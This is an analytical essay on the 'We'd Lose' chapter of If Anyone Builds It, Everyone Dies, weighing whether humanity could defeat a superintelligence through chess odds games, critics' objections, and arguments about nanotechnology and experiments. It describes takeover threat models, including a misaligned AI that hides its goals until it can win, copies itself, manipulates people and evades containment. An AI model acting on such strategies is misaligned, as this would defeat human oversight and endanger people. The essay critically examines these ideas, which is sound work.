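# "We'd Lose": the argument in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that humanity could not win against a superintelligence

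## What the chapter claims and what it takes for granted

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published by Little, Brown and Company in September 2025, is a book for general readers about the danger of artificial superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote it, are the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their thesis is that if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Jakub Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025). They spend little time on when that might happen, but they expect someone to build one eventually and want governments to halt the work first. The sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", argues one step of their case, that humanity could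 not win a conflict with such a machine.

The book defines a superintelligence as a machine intelligence that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, including inventing technologies, planning, and improving itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe it as "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a stricter standard. An AI could outdo every physicist at physics and every general at strategy and still face about eight billion people, whose institutions can do things that no single member can. Since the conflict in "We'd Lose" is with all of humanity, the argument requires an AI that meets the stricter standard, or a reason why one that meets the weaker standard would soon meet the stricter one. According to Kraus, the reasons they offer are that computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, and that an AI could hold more in memory and copy itself within minutes.

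An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers intended. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, "wants" to win, because it defends its pieces and lays traps as if it did. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, they state flatly that modern techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend.

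The first five chapters are about why there might be a conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow AIs rather than craft them. Training adjusts billions of numbers whose combined meaning nobody can read, so the makers cannot check what goals have formed, and those goals are likely to be strange. Chapter 5 is about whether a machine with strange goals might keep people around anyway. As Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the suggestions that humans could be useful to it, trade with it or make good pets. "We'd Lose" takes the conflict as given and is about who would win. In chapters 7 to 9 they tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that takes over the world. Kelsey Piper notes in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that Yudkowsky and Soares take pains to present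 Sable as one possible route among many, not as a forecast.

The chapter inherits many assumptions. Piper thinks the authors barely defend one of them, that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it long-term goals of its own. If someone could build a machine that was superhumanly good at answering questions but had no further aims, humanity would have no opponent to win or lose against.

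### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy calls, which are predictions one can make confidently without knowing the details, from hard calls, which one cannot make confidently. They consider it a hard call how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but an easy call that it would, just as one can predict that a person will lose to the chess engine Stockfish without naming the moves. They do not number the premises behind that prediction about humanity, so the list below is a reconstruction.

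1. An observer can know who will win a contest without knowing the moves.
2. A real conflict between humanity and a superintelligence is a contest in which greater intelligence decides the outcome.
3. An AI confined to computers can gain physical power and better technology than humanity has.
4. It can do so before humans stop it.
5. Humans cannot match it with AIs of their own or by enhancing themselves.

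Therefore humanity would lose.

Premise 1 is about what an observer can know. It supports the conclusion only if premise 2 is also true, because the side with more money, more soldiers or better luck wins many contests. Premises 3 and 4 connect the AI's intelligence to the places where people could be hurt. If either is false, the AI could meet the definition of superintelligence and still fail to defeat humanity. Premise 5 specifies the two sides. Without it, humans might have machines of similar ability working for them, and the definition of superintelligence would no longer determine which side was more intelligent.

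The book has an online supplement where the authors answer further questions. Its page for the chapter, *We'd Lose*, lists four questions that it skips because the book already covers them: how an AI could beat humanity in a fight (premises 1 and 2), how it could threaten anyone from inside a computer (premise 3), whether the technology is impossible science fiction (premise 3), and whether a decisive advantage would take long to develop (premise 4). A decisive advantage is a lead in technology or resources large enough that all opponents together cannot resist it.

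Much of the explicit defense of premise 5, and of the part of premise 4 that concerns containment, is online, where the authors expand on attempts to counter, contain or keep up with a superintelligence. The question list on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website answers "No" to whether people can exploit the AI's critical weakness and "No" to whether they can enhance humans to keep pace. To whether developers can keep the AI in a box, it answers "They won't," which is a prediction about developers and leaves open whether a box would hold if they used one. The authors also reject the idea that an AI would have to grow into a whole civilization before it became dangerous. They argue that the hard part with computers is solving a problem at all, and that volume and speed come soon after. On the suggestion that friendly AIs might defend humanity, Kraus reports their answer that nobody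 would know how to steer those systems either.

This last reply relies on the earlier chapters. If alignment turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, premise 5 would weaken even though nothing about the fight itself had changed. "We'd Lose" therefore depends on the rest of the book more than its title suggests.

### Three meanings of "lose"

At its mildest, "lose" could mean loss of control, where people can no longer direct an AI or switch it off, perhaps only for a time. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's easy call in roughly these terms, saying that by default the builders of superhuman AI lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten humanity's survival.

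Disempowerment is the permanent loss of human influence over the future. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add that people must also have lost every realistic means of regaining it. They point out that disempowered people might still survive, and even prosper. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive, and they say it needs a separate argument. Because people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and some could adapt to a severe disaster, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

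The book's title refers to literal human extinction. The Spectator's hostile review of October 2025, *The end is nigh*, fairly calls the title "neither hyperbole nor metaphor". But an argument that humanity would lose a conflict does not by itself show that everyone would die. Soares supplied the missing step on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he said that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Piper gives examples from the book, such as an AI that uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere or produces a great deal of waste heat. On this account, "We'd Lose" has to show that humanity would be defeated so completely that nobody could interfere with what the AI did next. The deaths would then follow from the AI's indifference to people, which chapter 5 argues for.

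The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* found that link weak because humans have overwhelming power over monkeys but have not exterminated them, even though doing so might sometimes serve human aims. A reader replied under the review that the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of all primate species. The reply shows that a stronger species can be deadly through indifference alone. But most primate species still exist, so the example falls far short of the "everyone" in the book's title.

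### How much rests on the step

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues analysed the book's thesis in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They specialise in safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers use to justify running something dangerous. They were testing a method for checking whether decision-makers understand the arguments they rely on, and they wanted a case with extreme stakes and deep uncertainty. They restated the thesis as the claim that a superintelligence built with current techniques causes "civilisational catastrophe", which is weaker than the claim that everyone dies. They then split this restated claim into four subclaims, all of which have to be true for it to hold.

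| Subclaim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Reachable | Current techniques can produce a superintelligence |
| Unaligned | Its goals do not protect human survival |
| Overpowers | It gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity and evades containment |
| Irreversible | The first lethal failure is final, and no usable warning comes before it |

"We'd Lose" is mostly about Overpowers. The book's thesis begins with "if anyone builds it", so it doesn't strictly need Reachable, which leaves three steps. The probability that all three are true is the probability of Unaligned, times that of Overpowers given Unaligned, times that of Irreversible given both. Someone who put each of these at 90 percent would put the whole at about 73 percent. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. If that figure rests on this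 argument, Yudkowsky must be at least 99.5 percent sure of Overpowers, given the steps before it, because the product can't be higher than any of its factors.

The evidence for such confidence is thin by engineering standards. Barrett and colleagues list eight examples of relevant evidence, most of which concern the growth of AI capabilities or the way trained systems acquire unintended goals. Only two bear directly on Overpowers. One is analysis of the cyber, financial and physical leverage open to a capable AI, which they class as grey literature. The other is published research showing that AI systems act faster than human institutions can decide. They write that one has to argue about a machine unlike anything that has existed from analogy, theory and the history of comparable transitions. They call such arguments weak and contested, "but not absent".

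They also bring out the assumption that a powerful misaligned AI would hide its misalignment until it was confident of winning, which they judge close enough to the truth to use. This matters a lot for the chapter because it means the AI chooses when to strike. An AI that struck too early would be weaker than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and people might beat it and learn from the attempt.

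### Who disputes it

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, reads the book as making three claims: people are on a path to superhuman AI, such systems will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure that they use it well. He calls the claim about power the "weakest link", arguing that some systems are too complex for any mind to predict, that a rogue AI would start with few resources, and that humans could consult other AIs. These are objections to premises 2, 3 and 5. Lee acknowledges that many people in the AI industry accept the claim about power and argue about alignment instead. Kraus takes a middle position and lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed among three questions that the book leaves open.

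The step is much less controversial within AI safety. Collier reports widespread agreement there that a superintelligence would be capable of world domination, and more disagreement about whether extinction would follow. Piper thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have their strongest argument here. In an older Cold Takes essay, *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligence. He argued that AIs of human ability could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. The agreement within AI safety may be weaker evidence than it seems, though, because people who think an AI could never win have less reason to enter the field.

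The agreement is also looser than it sounds. Malo Bourgon of MIRI, in another episode of Clearer Thinking, said that a superintelligence as far above people as people are above ants would "in principle, probably" give whoever had it a decisive advantage, which is much more hedged than the book's title. Collier later qualified the consensus she had reported. Commenting under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, she wrote that a superintelligence capable of taking over the world can of course do so, but that it is not at all clear to her that every misaligned superintelligence would have that ability. She thinks there is a wide range of ability in which AIs surpass human experts but still cannot take over single-handedly, and that the outcome in that range depends on how people respond. She would accept that the risk of everyone dying is unacceptably high, but she denies that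 the authors have shown that it *will* happen.

Buck Shlegeris, who works on keeping control of untrusted AIs at Redwood Research, is also unpersuaded of the thesis, because the book leaves out counterarguments he considers crucial. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he still calls the first two parts of the book, which include "We'd Lose" and the Sable story, the best available explanation for a general audience of the basic case for misalignment risk.

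A reviewer for the publication Transformer praised the passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns to explain why it is futile to predict how a superintelligence would kill people. The reviewer did not object to the claim that humanity would be beaten. Most of the complaints were about the prose. An article in The Spectator took up premise 3, noting that a new superintelligence would probably need human help at first and might have to manipulate people to get it.

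Some of this disagreement is about how large an intelligence gap each writer imagines. Piper compares the superintelligence to a parent and humanity to a five-year-old planning to steal cookies. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest people, with rival laboratories a few months behind. Both machines could exceed every human at almost every mental task, so both fit the book's definition. But it is much easier to believe that humanity would lose to Piper's than to Lee's.

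## Can the winner be predicted without predicting the moves?

People usually predict an outcome by working out the steps that lead to it, as an astronomer does when calculating where Mars will be next year from where the planets are now. That method fails with the chess engine Stockfish, because anyone who could predict each of its moves could play as well as it does by making those moves. The book calls the moves a hard call and the result an easy one. A person who expects to lose to Stockfish should also expect to be unable to say how, and that inability is no reason to doubt the loss.

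### Where the idea comes from

Yudkowsky worked this out in two blog posts in October 2008. In one of them, *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagined the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would have guessed that both would play whatever looked best to him. He concluded that his belief that Kasparov was the better player was a prediction about the end of the game. He expected the final position to be one of the vast number that count as wins for Kasparov.

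His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He can be confident without knowing where the drive starts, but he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the streets.

Unpredictability alone would not justify this confidence. A reader of the other post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, pointed out that an opponent who moves at random is also impossible to predict, yet one can be fairly sure of beating him. Yudkowsky had made a similar comparison, imagining a machine that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities he would give to each of Kasparov's possible moves. His predictions for any single move would be the same for the machine as for Kasparov, but the machine would be a much worse player because it would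 occasionally pick a terrible move.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, retells the comparison with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and gives the idea its later name. The name honours the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor rejected a story about a superhumanly intelligent character because neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure what an intelligent agent will do and more sure of the result. A person with unlimited computing power could calculate Deep Blue's moves, and the gap between predicting the moves and predicting the result would vanish. Real people can't do this, so knowing how good Deep Blue is gives them information that their guesses about single moves don't include. An unexpected move by Deep Blue is bad news for the other player, since Deep Blue has probably found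 something better than the move that player expected, whereas an unexpected move by the random machine is probably a blunder.

The claim that we can't predict a superintelligence's moves is better supported than the claim that we can predict the winner. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. The proof doesn't establish who would win, so confidence about that has to come from knowledge of the two sides.

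The book defines a superintelligence by its performance at mental tasks, so the argument also needs premise 2, that performance at mental tasks would decide the conflict. The chess comparison can obscure the need for that premise, because on Yudkowsky's account, calling Kasparov the better player means predicting that he will win. If "superintelligence" likewise meant "better than humanity at winning conflicts", humanity would lose by definition, and the only doubt would be whether anyone could build one.

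### How easy the call is in chess

In chess one can put a number on the confidence. Every rated player has an Elo rating, a measure of strength that comes from past results, and the gap between two ratings gives the weaker player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Players with equal ratings expect half a point each per game. At a rating gap of 400, the weaker player expects one point in eleven games. The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts Stockfish at 3700 and the human record, set by Magnus Carlsen, at 2882. The gap is 818, and 10 to the power of 818/400 is about 111, so Carlsen at his peak could expect about 1/112 of a point per game. Over 100 games, that is about 0.9 points, almost certainly from a couple of draws.

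The figure is only illustrative, because Carlsen earned his rating against people, while Stockfish's comes from a separate pool in which engines play each other. World Chess's *Chess Stockfish* lists the engine's rating only as "above 3500". If the rating were 3500, Carlsen could expect nearly three points in 100 games, and the winner would still be easy to predict.

Several facts about chess make it possible to predict the winner without predicting the moves. There is a long record of games, and everyone knows that Stockfish plays to win. The rules are fixed, so nothing off the board can change the result. Skill can also make a large difference to who wins.

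The inference fails when a game leaves no room for greater skill to matter. Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. A careful ten-year-old can learn to make none, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw with her. Arbital allows for this exception in domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play. In a lottery, skill has no effect on the chance of winning.

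Some systems are less like lotteries than they look, because a player who can keep correcting course doesn't have to predict far ahead. AI Impacts, a research group, uses the example of a pinball, whose position becomes about five times more uncertain with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks the ball hits, so no intelligence could predict its path any further. But good players still outscore bad ones on a real pinball machine, because its flippers let them hit the ball again.

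### Which of these conditions a conflict would meet

The easiest condition to accept is that the contest leaves room for skill. Wars and power struggles are far more complicated than tic-tac-toe, and planning and deception plainly affect them, though nobody knows how much luck would matter in a conflict with a superintelligence.

The AI's goal would be only partly known. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce aims that nobody could name in advance. But the chapter takes the conflict as given, and Arbital observes that people can be surer of an agent's intermediate strategies than of its final goals. An AI fighting humanity would presumably try not to be switched off, whatever its final goal.

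The real world doesn't have fixed rules as chess does. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but who knows that it won't knock the board over. Nobody could be so sure about a superintelligence. The lack of fixed rules probably helps the AI, since a cleverer opponent can find more of the unexpected options. It also helps people, because they could cut the power or bomb a data center, which Stockfish's opponents can't do within a chess game.

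The missing record seems to me the most serious gap.

 

In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer would bet their life savings on AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself chess, against all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day. They expect it to win 100 games before the humans win one. Nobody has held that match, but it would be only one step beyond the many games that people and chess engines have already played under the same rules. A war with a superintelligence would be a different kind of contest, so confidence about who would win has to come from a theory of what intelligence can do.

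### Lee's objections to the chess comparison

Timothy B. Lee criticizes the comparison with chess in his review for Understanding AI. Both chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for an engine to look many moves ahead. Generals, he writes, know much less about what they face, and battles seldom go as they planned. One of Lee's readers added that it is fairly easy to tell who is ahead at any point in a chess game.

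These differences weaken the comparison without clearly favoring humanity. Hidden information adds luck, which helps the weaker side, but it also allows deception, which helps the cleverer one. In poker, a beginner can easily win a single hand against a professional but will almost certainly lose over thousands of hands. Luck would likewise matter less in a long conflict with many decisions than in one decided by a single early discovery. Yudkowsky's airport example also partly answers Lee, because the friend in it arrives without knowing the traffic in advance, although nobody is trying to stop the friend.

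Lee's objection about starting forces is harder to answer. Chess players start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, but a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. His example is the scientists who helped the Allies win the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard worked on the atomic bomb and Alan Turing on breaking German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Only governments could mobilize the resources their ideas required, and less brilliant politicians stayed in charge.

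The wartime example shows that ideas need resources behind them, but it is a poor test of the chapter's claim. Fermi and Turing weren't trying to take power from Roosevelt and Churchill, and the difference in intelligence between any two people is small compared with the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Chess is a better test because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces.

### Odds games

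In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested how many extra pieces an amateur needs to beat the chess engine Stockfish. He was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a grandmaster. titotal put his own strength at about 1100, which would give him one chance in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14 in a normal game. With the engine's queen removed, he lost only one game in ten. He avoided blunders and traded pieces whenever he could, because even trades increased his proportional advantage. By the usual count, he started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, and trading off the knights and bishops would leave him with 27 to 18. When Stockfish gave up two bishops, he won two games out of four. When it gave up a rook, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to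 get a win.

He concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome. That is surely right, since a player with only a king can't checkmate anyone. But his results also reflected a weakness of Stockfish, which chooses its moves as if its opponent were equally strong and so doesn't set traps that would catch an amateur.

Volunteers have since adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with pieces missing. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kolby Mcgowan describes generating more than 400,000 training games in which a network playing without one of its pieces faces one that imitates humans. The resulting bots avoid trades and keep the position complicated. By December 2025, a person had to be nearly as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against a bot without its queen, according to Leela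 Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). An 1100-rated player would therefore have little chance against that bot.

The adapted Leela has also done better against grandmasters than earlier engines did. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024) lists four earlier matches in which an engine played without a knight, with 15 minutes per player and 10 seconds added per move. The grandmasters won all four, by 5–1, 6–3, 4–2 and 4–2. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the adapted Leela, at the same handicap and speed, won 14 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, drew two and lost two.

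Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost heavily to Leela at knight odds and then lost at rook odds. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, reported the knight-odds match in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and the rook-odds match in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The latest results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), which covers games where Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. In the table, "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes per player for the game, plus two seconds for each move.

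| Date | Leela's handicap | Time | Opponent | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Lenderman | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| May 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Mid-2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 9.5 of 14 (68%) |
| February to December 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5 of 59 (75%) |
| November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Players in Jerusalem with an average rating of 2166 | 22 of 31 (71%) |
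| March 2026 | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong | 14 of 34 (41%) |

Xiong was the only one of the grandmasters and international masters in the 2026 challenge to come out ahead at that speed.

So skill can make up for a lot of material, more than strong players expected a few years ago. Time also matters a lot. Leela Chess Zero estimates from the two sets of rook-odds games that people play about 600 Elo points better in the slow games than in the fast ones. At the slow speed, rook odds should be enough for an international master to break even, and knight odds enough for a strong grandmaster. Even then, people had to play very accurately to win. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97 percent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

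Practice helped both sides. Xiong had a losing record on his first day, and he credited his eventual win partly to the many very fast games he had already played against the queen-odds bots. Leela had trained on huge numbers of games at a handicap. In a first conflict between people and a superintelligence, neither side would have earlier conflicts to learn from, although the AI might be able to simulate some.

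None of this shows how large an advantage would offset superior intelligence in the real world, because nobody knows what would correspond to a queen, as titotal himself says. He thinks it would have to be far more than 30 percent more people, since generals have won battles while vastly outnumbered, and he grants that secrets, new technology and betrayal favor the more intelligent side. But he thinks humanity's advantage could be enormous if people caught the AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and servers. One of his readers replied that an AI would not announce itself at its weakest moment. Unlike a chess engine, which has to play with the pieces it is given, an AI that could hide might wait until it had more resources.

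The value of extra material also depends on the player's skill. titotal quotes an estimate by Kaufman that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder it away. Humanity's armies and factories would likewise be worth much less against a superintelligence if people used them as badly as an eight-year-old uses a knight.

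### Winning without being better at everything

A superior opponent can have blind spots and still win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* describes positions called fortresses, in which one side has more pieces but no way to break through. Beginners can see that such a position is a draw, but Stockfish may evaluate it as winning. In an April 2025 game recounted in The Spectator Australia, Leela gave up its queen to set up a fortress that Stockfish had not foreseen, though Stockfish still won the match. The post concludes that an AI could fail at some puzzles that people find easy and still be able to take over the world.

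This is a good reply to anyone who lists things that AI can't do, but it works only if the opponent can't steer the contest toward the AI's blind spot. At chess, people sometimes can. In the discussion under Kaufman's report of Nakamura's defeat, an amateur named Pablo Ignacio Restrepo posted three games he had played against Leela at the same speed, also with an extra rook. He drew all three by locking up the position and moving a single piece back and forth, though this was easier because the bots tend to accept a draw when they are far behind. Humanity might not need to defeat a superintelligence either, if it could hold a position that the AI couldn't break, but it would have to hold that position for as long as the AI existed.

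Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that the AI would start with weaker forces mainly by denying that it would stay behind. Their online supplement, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair", which is milder than the chapter's title. It then discusses technologies that an advanced AI might develop. A chess engine that starts without its queen can't invent a new piece, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could do the equivalent. Their claim that the winner is easy to predict depends on this.

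## Could intelligence be turned into physical power quickly enough?

A superintelligence would begin as software on machines that people own, power and repair. To defeat humanity, it would have to gain control of physical things and develop better technology than people have (premise 3), and do both before anyone stopped it (premise 4). Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to start with equipment that already exists.

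### Acting from inside a computer

Yudkowsky and Soares write on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that being on a computer connected to the internet "isn't much of a limitation" for an AI. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another page on the site, describes how an AI could manage without its own industry. It could run on people's computers, take control of their industrial machines, and use their robots and laboratories to build better ones until it no longer needed people. It could also copy itself onto every computer it could reach. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025.

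In the book's story, Sable gets much of what it wants through people. According to The Spectator's review, it gathers followers who happily serve it, funds criminals to do its bidding, and pays for a laboratory with money from a person it has manipulated. Holden Karnofsky makes the same point in Cold Takes by imagining a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization on Earth using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them and, for the same reason, about AIs without bodies.

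This part of the case is convincing. Plenty of people already earn money, hire staff and run companies without meeting anyone. A superintelligence would find it much harder to do without people altogether, because a great many workers supply the electricity, spare parts and new chips that computers need. A reader of Lee's review in Understanding AI wondered whether a superintelligence could manage on existing energy supplies or would have to spend a decade fighting for planning permission, as human data center developers do.

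Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, accepts that superintelligent systems would at some point be limited by their inability to act directly in the physical world. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he predicts that they would then invest heavily in robotics and create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories, much as governments converted factories in wartime. Nobody could convert the car industry in secret, but secrecy might be unnecessary because robots would be useful and the factories' owners might be glad to make them.

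### Cavalry and conquistadors

Kraus quotes the book's comparison of humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. The regiment would lose to weapons its officers had never imagined and could not have prepared for by studying the ones they knew. That supports the claim that people can lose without being able to say how. But the soldiers on the two sides are equally intelligent. The modern side wins because it has two more centuries of science and industry behind it and arrives with its equipment already built. A new superintelligence would start out less like that army than like a modern engineer who went back to 1825 alone. She would be no match for the regiment until someone gave her money, workers and several years.

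The chapter also compares humanity to the Aztecs facing guns, in the passage that Transformer's reviewer admired. Guns were only part of why the Aztecs lost. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Hernán Cortés and his men out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, with heavy losses. Smallpox from Europe then killed much of the city's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. When Cortés returned to besiege the city in 1521, tens of thousands of local allies from Tlaxcala and other places hostile to the Aztecs made up most of his army.

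The epidemic was luck for the Spaniards, so it is not evidence of what intelligence can do. The alliances are better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares than the guns are. A few hundred foreigners with little of their own overthrew an empire by joining its enemies, who had their own reasons for helping. An AI could also look for allies among the many human groups already in conflict with each other.

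Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relies on parables and analogies where its title would lead readers to expect evidence. The criticism is fair for these two comparisons, because both are about a side that already has better technology, and neither shows that intelligence could produce such technology within months. Yudkowsky and Soares turn to biology to argue that it could.

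### Algae, ribosomes and diamond

The argument in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the book's website, begins with machines that already exist. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimeter wide, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes read instructions from a molecule called messenger RNA and assemble proteins to match. Porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria all use nearly identical ribosomes with different instructions. Proteins can also help make other materials, such as bone. Tiny factories that copy themselves and follow instructions are therefore possible, and an AI that understood the instructions well enough could write its own instructions.

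Yudkowsky and Soares expect a designer to do better than evolution because evolution is slow and can't plan. By their figures, a new gene that gives its carriers a 3 percent advantage in reproduction needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, and it has only a 6 percent chance of spreading at all. Evolution is also bad at producing changes that are useful only in combination. If a design needs five genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. In giraffes, for example, a nerve between the brain and the throat runs all the way down the neck, around the main artery from the heart and back up, because the route was direct in their fishlike ancestors and no single small change would have straightened it.

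Evolution is also limited in its materials. Weak forces fold proteins into shape, which makes proteins easy to modify by small mutations but much weaker than diamond. In 1992 the engineer Eric Drexler analyzed machines that would build things by putting atoms directly where they were needed, a process called mechanosynthesis. Robert Freitas, who studies medical uses of such machines, calculated in 1998 that an artificial blood cell made of diamond or a similar crystal could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. Yudkowsky and Soares think his exact design could plausibly fail, but they doubt that every alternative would.

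Yudkowsky and Soares correctly point out that aircraft can carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds. Engineers have beaten evolution at many tasks, but they have never built a machine that gathers its own materials and copies itself in the wild. Algae prove that such a machine can exist with the abilities of algae, but not that anyone could build one out of diamond.

In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to have commercial factories of this kind by 2030. In one of the group's simulations, a tool tip was meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The better of two versions failed four times out of five because the atoms tended to come away with the tip. In a later, more detailed simulation by the group, that version succeeded every time. The group also calculated that two such tools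 would fuse if their tips met. Its only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. The team then switched to silicon, which is easier to work with.

This history shows that calculations on paper can miss the obstacles that matter in the laboratory. It is also a reason to doubt confident predictions of when a technology will arrive. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. But a small, underfunded project is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do, and diamond is only one of a vast number of possible materials.

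Yudkowsky and Soares say on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book, because humanity would lose even to an AI that lacked it. Without nanotechnology, the AI would need some other source of a decisive advantage, and it would probably have to rely for longer on factories and workers that people could withdraw.

### How much experiments would slow it down

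Lee quotes the book's "best wild guess" that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA and design new forms of life. The guess makes more sense given the authors' estimate that such a machine could think at least 10,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, it could do about 190 years of thinking in a week. But living things would grow no faster, so the AI could do 27 years of thinking while it waited a day for a batch of algae to double.

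Yudkowsky and Soares take up this problem in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the trip would still take 72 minutes, so it would be only 2.5 times as fast. The same arithmetic applies to research. If *t* is the share of the time that goes on thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then

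overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − t) + t/s)

Suppose thinking takes up 90 percent of a project and experiments take up the rest. Thinking 10,000 times faster would then make the project only about ten times faster, so work that would take people 20 years would still take about two years.

The authors reply that the time for experiments isn't fixed. A better thinker could find the answer in existing data, choose quicker tests, run many at once, or build a device that works whichever theory is right. In the example above, if better thinking made nine out of ten experiments unnecessary, the speed-up would rise from 10 times to nearly 100 times, and the 20 years would shrink to about two and a half months. So the disagreement is mostly about how many experiments better thinking can replace.

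One of their examples is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Photographs of a solar eclipse confirmed it in 1919, but careful physicists already had good reason to believe it because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. Planets are an easy case, though, because a few simple laws govern their motion, while a cell contains thousands of kinds of molecules that affect one another. Their other example, the Human Genome Project, is closer to the subject but less impressive. It finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule, a speed-up of about 15 percent, although researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods.

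Testing many designs at once looks more promising. Specialized AI models can already design new proteins, and a laboratory can make and test them in batches. If each design had a 10 percent chance of attaching to its target molecule, independently of the others, a batch of 20 would have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one that worked. But someone would still have to make the proteins to learn which designs were good, and a protein that attaches to its target is far simpler than an organism.

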